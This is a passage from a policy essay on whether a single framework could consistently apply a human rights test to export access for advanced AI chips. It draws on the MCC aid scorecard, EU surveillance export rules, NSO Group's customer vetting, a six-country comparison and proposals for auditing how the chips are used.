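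Developing countries have a different complaint, that others make the rules without consulting them. At a summit in Havana in September 2023, the G77, a UN group of more than 130 developing countries, rejected technological monopolies that hold back their development. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese-drafted resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. More than 140 states had co-sponsored it. The BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India and South Africa, called in July 2025 for AI governance centred on the UN, with fair access for poorer countries.

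Their objection applies strongly to the diffusion rule, which set a limit for each middle-tier country without giving it a say. Winter-Levy warned at the time that other nations might see American values as being imposed by coercion. The objection is weaker against a refusal aimed at a particular police force. Some of the governments that signed these statements jail their critics, and a government that demands access on behalf of its people may mainly want it for itself. Patients in those countries would have a better claim to access than the ministers who speak for them.

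Governments agree on more than the dispute suggests. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on trustworthy AI, also without a vote, with China among the co-sponsors. It calls on states to refrain from using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. Governments that reject ranking countries have therefore accepted, at least on paper, that some uses of AI are off limits to everyone. An allocator that refused to supply face-matching software for tracking dissidents could cite the resolution to any of these governments.

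### When security and rights point the same way

Defenders of the American controls have a good answer to the charge of mixed motives. A state that watches millions of its citizens with no court to stop it may be dangerous to them and to its neighbours for some of the same reasons. US intelligence agencies count mass surveillance among the dangers of AI, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Washington listed Hikvision and SenseTime both to compete with China and to keep American parts out of the surveillance system in Xinjiang. If either reason was enough on its own, the decision was right, even if most of the officials involved cared only about competition.

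This explains individual decisions about China, but it doesn't describe American policy as a whole, because elsewhere the two reasons point to different decisions and the human rights reason loses. The Emirates got chips despite the life sentences and the allegations about Sudan, while a quota limited Iceland's access. China got better chips when the suppliers agreed to share the revenue. Showing that human rights help to drive American policy would require a case in which the United States refused advanced AI to a useful friend because of how it treats people, and accepted a loss by doing so. None of the major decisions of these two years is such a case.

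The motive also affects how long a good decision lasts. Controls that protect Uyghurs only as a side effect of competing with China are at risk whenever Washington and Beijing make a deal, as the suspended rule on subsidiaries showed. Dissidents have no reason to refuse this help, but they should not count on it. To make the protection outlast the next trade truce, officials would have to write the human rights reason into the rule and set conditions for lifting it that a payment or a peace agreement could not meet.

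## Whether one framework could apply the test consistently

Even if the rules for AI access included human rights, officials could still bend them for a friendly state. A framework applies a test consistently if it gives the same answer to any two applications that are alike under its stated criteria, whoever sends them. Outsiders can check this only if the allocator publishes its criteria in advance, uses the same kind of evidence for every applicant, gives reasons for its decisions, allows appeals and grants few waivers.

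Officials can meet each of these conditions on paper and still favour allies. They can publish criteria vague enough to fit any decision, or rely on Amnesty's reports for one country and an ambassador's assurances for another. Reasons matter most for approvals, which exporting governments rarely explain. People a sale would endanger need a right of appeal as much as the company that wants to make it. Waivers are few enough if knowing an applicant's alliances would not help an outsider predict the decision once they know its record and its plans for the chips.

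### A scorecard for foreign aid

The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), an American aid agency, has come closest to meeting these conditions. Congress created it in 2004 to make large grants to poor countries that govern themselves relatively well. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Millennium Challenge Corporation* (2026), it has signed 50 grant agreements, called compacts, with 33 countries. A compact lasts five years and is usually worth $100 million to $700 million.

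The Millennium Challenge Corporation gives every country below a certain income a scorecard of 22 indicators from outside bodies such as the World Bank, covering government, economic policy, health and education. Its *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requires a country to pass at least 11 of them, including Personal Freedom and either Control of Corruption or Government Accountability. A country passes most indicators by scoring above the median for countries with similar incomes, but Personal Freedom has a fixed pass mark, so the scorecard combines a comparative test with a threshold test.

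The Millennium Challenge Corporation's *Guide to the MCC Scorecard Indicators for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) explains how the agency calculates its Personal Freedom score. It takes a World Bank score for free expression and political participation, which runs from about –2.5 to 2.5, multiplies it by 16.16 and adds 37.24. To pass, a country needs a result above 25, which means a World Bank score above about –0.76. The agency chose this formula to preserve the pass mark it had used with Freedom House's civil liberties score, which was out of 60.

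Passing does not guarantee a country a grant, because a board then chooses among the candidates. In the first round, in 2004, the board picked 16 countries and used its discretion in seven cases, according to *An MCA Scorecard* (Lucas 2007). The board soon became stricter. Rose and Wiebe (2015), in *Focus on Policy Performance*, found that 93 per cent of the countries chosen for compacts in the first ten years met the criteria when first selected. The only exceptions were Mozambique and, twice, Georgia, an American ally. In 2004 both countries had begun reforms that the data did not yet show.

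That count leaves out some milder favours. The board chose Jordan, another ally, which met the formal criteria but failed all three indicators of democracy. It had passed over Ethiopia, Rwanda and Vietnam for failing the same three. The Kyrgyz Republic got into a smaller programme for countries that had nearly passed, although it was below the median on all six indicators of good government. It was hosting an American air base at the time. But the board never chose Egypt, an ally that met the same formal criteria as Jordan. Outsiders can't be sure why, because the board meets in private and says little about the countries it passes over.

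This is still an impressive record for a board chaired by the secretary of state, with government officials in five of its nine seats. But Washington gave up fairly little by being strict, because the MCC handled less than 5 per cent of American foreign aid and strategic partners could get money elsewhere. Rose and Wiebe calculate that a quarter of all US aid commitments from 2004 to 2012 went to Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan. An allocator of advanced chips has no second supply to offer strategic partners that fail the test.

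In late 2025 the MCC changed the test. Until then a country had to pass Control of Corruption and one of two Freedom House scores. Charles Kenny's *The Millennium Challenge Corporation’s New Country Scorecards Discriminate Against Development Impact*, published by the Center for Global Development, lists nine countries, including Ecuador and Bolivia, that pass the new scorecard but would have failed the old corruption hurdle. Saldinger's *Millennium Challenge Corporation changes country selection criteria* (2025) reported that the agency had quietly released the new scorecards in November. In December the board chose Ecuador for a compact and Bolivia for the smaller programme. The Millennium Challenge Corporation's *Report on the Selection of Eligible Countries for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) gives the board's reasons, including Ecuador's strong scorecard and the chance to strengthen partnerships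 in the Western Hemisphere.

There was a respectable case for the change. The Center for Global Development's *A Quick Look at MCC’s New Scorecards* notes that development experts had complained for years about giving so much weight to surveys of how corrupt a country seems. But an allocator that can rewrite its criteria weeks before a decision can follow every rule and still reach the decision it wants, so publishing criteria in advance does little good unless they also stay fixed for several years.

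Kenny mainly objects that fixed pass marks favour richer countries. Under the new rules, 62 per cent of countries in the richest group pass, but only 33 per cent in the poorest. A human rights test for access to AI would also favour richer countries, since a poor state with weak courts and badly trained police will tend to score worse than a rich one that represses people efficiently.

Since 2025 the board of the Millennium Challenge Corporation has also considered "America First" priorities, which the Congressional Research Service says have no basis in the statute and no public method of assessment. The agency ended compacts with Timor-Leste, Malawi, Togo and Lesotho without posting its notifications to Congress, which it used to make public. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) describes its partners as countries that meet the criteria and "align with U.S. interests",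 although its founders had pledged to insulate the money from strategic aims. The board may soon be unable to decide anything, because only one of its four private members is left and his term ends in December 2026.

### Whether countries reform in order to pass

Supporters of the MCC say governments improve in order to qualify. A 2006 Harvard study, which the USAID Office of Inspector General (2018) reviewed, found that candidate countries improved on about 25 per cent more indicators after President Bush announced the agency than before. The researchers thought they had too little data to be sure.

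Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher (2012), in *Does conditionality work?*, studied corruption, then the one indicator every country had to pass. They compared countries just below the median, which had a realistic chance of passing, with the rest. In VoxEU's *Fighting corruption through performance-based aid*, they report that the countries just below the median improved more, even before the agency opened. The effect weakened as it became clear that the money would be less than promised and slow to arrive. They found no significant effect among the worst quarter of countries. Countries already above the median did not try harder either, perhaps because they doubted that the agency would ever cut them off.

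Bradley Parks and Caroline Davis recorded how 118 governments responded to the Millennium Challenge Corporation's criteria between 2004 and 2010, and found an effect in 45. Parks writes in Brookings' *Where has the Millennium Challenge Corporation succeeded and failed to incentivize reform* that the effect was strongest where a president or prime minister already wanted to qualify. Governments that usually voted with the United States at the UN were less likely to reform, probably because they expected American money anyway.

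The effect also depends on what the government has to give up. The Center for Global Development's *Does the MCC Effect Exist?* (2013) describes a survey of more than 600 officials and development workers, who thought the criteria had much more influence on business registration and corruption than on democratic rights. This is weak evidence, because only about 30 per cent of the people approached replied and they were reporting impressions. But the finding is plausible, since a ruler can simplify company registration without risking his job.

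The evidence suggests that a published test for AI access might persuade a government just below the threshold to pass a law regulating surveillance or let judges approve wiretaps. It gives little reason to expect that the hypothetical kingdom would free its critics. Chips might be a stronger incentive for the kingdom than a road is for Togo, but nobody has tested that.

### Resource sales and surveillance exports

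The philosopher Leif Wenar has proposed a simpler rule for trade in oil and minerals. He argues that a country's resources belong to its people, so a dictator who sells them without any possibility of the people's consent is selling stolen goods. In 2008 he suggested that buyers identify such regimes by Freedom House's worst rating and refuse to trade with them. If China kept buying the oil, importing countries would tax Chinese goods up to the oil's value and hold the money in trust for the people who owned it.

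His moral argument does not transfer to AI, because the chips belong to the company that sells them, but his method could. An outside body gives the rating, the consequence follows automatically, and the line is so low that few governments are near it. On political rights, Saudi Arabia, China and the United Arab Emirates all get the worst rating. But the method then relies heavily on one American organisation, which received most of its money from the US government until the cuts of 2025. An allocator could reduce this problem by refusing only states that several monitors rate at the bottom, where they tend to agree.

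The European Union does not rate countries in this way. Under its Regulation 2021/821, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses, an exporter needs a licence for surveillance equipment that is not on the control list if its government warns that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. If the exporter discovers this itself, it must tell the government, which decides whether to require a licence. The rule applies only to items specially designed for covert surveillance through information and telecommunication systems, so it could cover an AI tool made to read dissidents' messages but not a general-purpose chip. CSET made a similar recommendation for AI software, to control particular end uses and end users.

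Twenty-seven governments apply the EU's export control regulation, each with its own evidence. To keep their decisions consistent, the regulation requires a government to check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical sale. If one has, the government must consult that state, and explain its decision if it approves the sale anyway. This is a good rule that an allocator of AI could copy, though the explanation goes to another government and the public may never see it.

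In March 2023 the United States and about two dozen other governments endorsed a voluntary code of conduct on export controls and human rights. They promised to take human rights into account when licensing technology that buyers could misuse, and to share information. The code has no scores, common evidence or penalties, so it is hard to say what would violate it. The United States still loosened controls on the United Arab Emirates three years later.

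### How NSO vetted its customers

A company can also write its own test. The Israeli firm NSO Group sells Pegasus, which lets police and intelligence agencies read the contents of a target's phone. From 2020 its staff gave each proposed sale an initial risk level, then set a final one after studying the country's human rights record and surveillance laws. A committee of the board could veto the riskiest sales. In its June 2021 *Transparency and Responsibility Report*, NSO Group stated that it had disconnected five customers for misuse since 2016. The company turned down about 15 per cent of possible new Pegasus sales in the year to April 2021 because of human rights concerns, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Has NSO phone hacking co finally gone transparent*.

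Less than three weeks after that report, newspapers in several countries began publishing evidence that governments had used Pegasus against journalists, lawyers and activists. NSO disputed much of it. In October 2021 the High Court in London published its finding that agents of Dubai's ruler, who is also the Emirati prime minister, had used Pegasus in 2020 to hack the phones of his former wife and her lawyers. In 2016 researchers had already traced an attempt to hack the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati activist, to NSO's software. The US Commerce Department restricted exports to the company the month after the court published its finding.

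NSO's vetting failed partly because the people who ran it stood to gain from the sales. The vetting committee's five members were the chief executive, the general counsel, the executive chairman and two people from Novalpina, the investment firm that backed NSO. NSO estimated that it had lost over $100 million by cutting customers off. It also did not publish the scores or the names of its customers, so nobody could compare its decisions or appeal against them.

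The company also could not see what its customers did, because it had built Pegasus so that outsiders, including its own staff, could not read the customers' logs. NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) counts 56 customers in 31 countries and admits that even rigorous checks cannot guarantee responsible use. Amnesty International complained in *NSO Group’s new transparency report is “another missed opportunity”* that the 2021 report ignored remedies for victims. NSO has since become less open. Its latest report leaves out how many customers it rejected or suspended, as Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) pointed out in *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims*.

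| Scheme | Public criteria | Same evidence for all | Reasons | Appeal | Departures from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC scorecard | Yes, but changed in 2025 | Yes | Only for countries it picks | None | Few at first selection |
| Wenar's proposal | Yes | Yes | The rating itself | None | None |
| EU surveillance rule | Yes, in general terms | No | To other governments | Exporters can go to national courts | Each government judges the risk |
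| 2023 code of conduct | Very general | No | None | None | Nothing definite to depart from |
| NSO's vetting | In outline | Nobody outside can tell | None | None | Secret |

### Six countries, four rules

Suppose one allocator had to judge the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, Israel, China and the United States, treating the United States like any other applicant. The scores below are for 2024 and come from Freedom House's 2025 edition and V-Dem's 2025 report.

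| Country | Freedom House, 2024 (of 100) | V-Dem regime type, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 18 | Closed autocracy |
| Saudi Arabia | 9 | Closed autocracy |
| India | 63 | Electoral autocracy |
| Israel | 73 | Electoral democracy |
| China | 9 | Closed autocracy |
| United States | 84 | Liberal democracy |

Both American ratings fell in 2025.

For the fixed line, the allocator can borrow the MCC's pass marks of 17 out of 40 and 25 out of 60, which add up to 42 out of 100. The example for the comparative rule assumes enough chips for three countries. The example for the end-use rule has two orders, one for hospital chips that inspectors may check and one for software to identify people in protest footage. The alliance rule admits countries that Washington has given a formal military status. Israel and Saudi Arabia are "major non-NATO allies", and India and the Emirates are "major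 defence partners".

| Country | Fixed line | Comparative | End use: hospitals | End use: protest footage | Alliance | US treatment, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Refuse | Refuse | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Government bodies need no licence for advanced chips |
| Saudi Arabia | Refuse | Refuse | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Licence needed, large sale approved in 2025 |
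| India | Approve | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Approve | No general licence requirement |
| Israel | Approve | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Approve | No general licence requirement |
| China | Refuse | Refuse | Approve, if inspectors get in | Refuse | Refuse | Somewhat older chips case by case, newest barred |
| United States | Approve | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Does not apply | Makes the rules |

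Current US treatment of these countries fits the alliance rule best, though it is more lenient towards the Emirates than towards Saudi Arabia. The Emirates and India are now in the same favoured export group, although their Freedom House scores differ by 45 points. Saudi Arabia and China have the same score, yet a Saudi state company got approval for Nvidia's most advanced chips while China could not buy them.

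Any fixed line from 18 to 62 would give the same answers for this group, because none of its members is near the middle, where dozens of other countries are. But if the allocator instead admitted only countries that V-Dem counts as democracies, India would fail. If it refused every state that locks up peaceful critics or holds people without charge, it might have to refuse all six. India kept the student activist Umar Khalid in jail for more than five years without trial. Israel was holding more than 3,000 Palestinians without charge at the end of 2024. In 2025 the United States detained a Turkish student for six weeks after she co-wrote an article about Gaza in her university's newspaper.

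The comparative rule is more fragile because a country's result depends on which others apply. If there were enough chips for four countries, the Emirates would get some, since its record is the best of the worst three. If Denmark also applied, India would get none, even though its record had not changed.

The scores also depend on which territories are counted with each country. Freedom House grades the West Bank, Gaza and Indian-administered Kashmir separately, so Israel's 73 and India's 63 leave out much of what critics accuse those governments of. Since a human rights record covers everyone under a government's power, both scores are too high. An allocator could combine the territories' scores with the country's, but it would have to decide how much weight to give each, and the governments would dispute the weights.

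Only the end-use rule produces the same result for every country. Who is applying matters less because the allocator relies on inspectors, though they may find it far harder to work in Riyadh or Beijing than in Tel Aviv.

### Fixed lines or judgement

Measurement error makes a fixed line unfair to countries near it. Suppose a country's true score is exactly on the line, and errors are equally likely to push its published score up or down. It then passes about half the time. If the errors are independent from year to year, its chance of passing five years running is about 3 per cent, although nothing in the country has changed. Errors tend to persist, so real results change less often than this, but they do change. The MCC's board dropped Benin, Sierra Leone and Kosovo after they narrowly failed. A writer for the Center for Global Development argued that because the data are so imprecise,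 the agency should cut off an existing partner only for an identifiable pattern of actions.

If officials use judgement instead, they can correct such errors, but they can also make exceptions for friends. One compromise is to allow judgement only within five points of the line at 42. A score above 47 would mean approval, a score below 37 would mean refusal, and officials would have to give written reasons for any decision in between. None of the six countries is in that band, so an American official who wanted to supply the Emirates would need an explicit waiver.

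Some analysts see this loss of freedom as a drawback. In 2025, writers at the Carnegie Endowment advised Washington to tell foreign governments that they could move up a tier, but not exactly which reforms it would take, because vagueness preserves bargaining power. That is sensible for getting the best deal but a bad way to encourage reform, since the kingdom cannot know whether freeing its critics would be enough. It also means that nobody can show that a decision was wrong. The same writers doubted that officials could negotiate dozens of separate deals and handle thousands of licences, which is a practical argument for clear rules.

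### Who decides

A government that allocates access has allies to protect, and a company has sales to make. Index makers face less of these pressures, but they are unelected and would be heavily lobbied if one point on their scale could change a country's allocation by thousands of chips. UN bodies have often judged countries along political lines.

One framework could apply the test more consistently if outside monitors scored records, officials decided on licences, and a court checked that the officials had followed the criteria and given reasons. The MCC has the first two parts but no court. The people most likely to be harmed would also need to be able to bring a case. The 2019 British judgment on arms sales to Saudi Arabia depended on a campaign group being able to bring one. Under most export rules, only the company that wants to sell has a direct interest in appealing.

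Several countries could share the decision on chips, because American, Dutch, Japanese, Taiwanese and South Korean companies all supply essential parts or machines. A joint panel would make it harder for any one government to excuse its ally, though members might also agree to excuse each other's allies.

If the allocator published every decision with the applicant's score and the intended use, outsiders could also check for favouritism without any new institution. The threat of exposure might restrain officials more than an appeal that takes four years.

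### Getting access back

A state that loses access needs to know how to regain it, and should be able to do so while the goods are still useful. The MCC's November 2025 scorecards used World Bank data for 2023. On the same timetable, if the kingdom freed its critics in early 2026, the improvement would first count in November 2028, by which time the chips it originally ordered would be out of date.

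Öhler and his co-authors suggest measuring a government against its own past, because the worst performers gave up on beating the others. This would give the kingdom a reason to free half its critics this year. But a government could earn access by slightly improving an appalling record, and could even make things worse first to improve later. It might be better to tie each refusal to particular acts, such as the imprisonment of named people, and to review it within a set number of months once the government has put those acts right. The allocator could then check directly that the prisoners had been released, without waiting for an index.

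A route back also has to work in practice, which the Leahy laws' exception for governments that punish offenders has seldom done.

### Whether an allocator would bind itself

The MCC's record suggests that governments accept strict rules most readily when little depends on them. Even when a rule has no exceptions, officials can favour allies at another stage. The State Department's Leahy law has no waiver, for example, but Israeli units go through a slower procedure, so a waiver is rarely needed. An allocator could likewise grant no waivers for AI but never finish its file on an ally. Deadlines for findings would therefore matter as much as limits on waivers, with access refused if officials miss a deadline.

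The United States seems unlikely to accept a consistent human rights test for all advanced chips. It would have had to refuse chips to the Emirates during a war in which the Emirates supported it. It might accept such a test for a short list of surveillance products, where sales are small and the harm is easy to foresee. Governments already do something similar with torture equipment. Since 2006, the EU has banned exports to any country, ally or not, of goods that have no practical use except execution or torture.

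### Conditions on use

An allocator can avoid ranking governments by attaching the same conditions to every sale. It might forbid all customers to use the AI to identify peaceful protesters or to search private messages for criticism of the government. A breach would show up sooner than a change in a human rights index, and a customer that lost access could regain it by ending the forbidden use.

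How consistently one framework could apply the test depends on what the allocator can see. Belfield proposes regular anonymous usage reports from the largest data centres and, later, inspections. One method is to send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run may fail to answer in time, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. This would help to find a secret attempt to train a powerful model, which is Belfield's concern, but an auditor could not use it to tell whether a declared cluster was analysing X-rays or searching dissidents' emails.

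A company that hosts a model could detect misuse, but its customers may demand secrecy, as NSO's did. A 2018 US law also lets American authorities demand data that American companies store abroad, so India might reasonably refuse to send its police files through an American company's system. Independent auditors in a third country, working from logs with personal details deleted, could meet part of that objection. But deleting those details would make misuse harder to recognise, since the name of the person being searched for is often the best clue.

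Officials can still treat countries unequally when they enforce the rules. They could audit the republic every month and the kingdom never, or accept the kingdom's explanation for a breach that would lead them to close the republic's account. Choosing whom to audit partly by lottery would limit this. The human rights record could then decide how often a customer's name is entered. A government with a record of jailing critics would get more audits but face the same rules and penalties as everyone else. Setting the odds of an audit demands much less of a rough score than deciding who gets chips at all.

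Conditions on use protect nobody if the customer can ignore them. They are weakest for open-weight models and for chips in buildings that inspectors cannot enter. In those cases, the allocator has to decide before the sale, and the buyer's record is some of the best evidence it has. It can also ask the buyer to accept monitoring. If the kingdom's interior ministry insists on running everything on its own machines with no outside checks, the allocator can refuse the order for that reason alone, and refuse any other police force that insists on the same terms.
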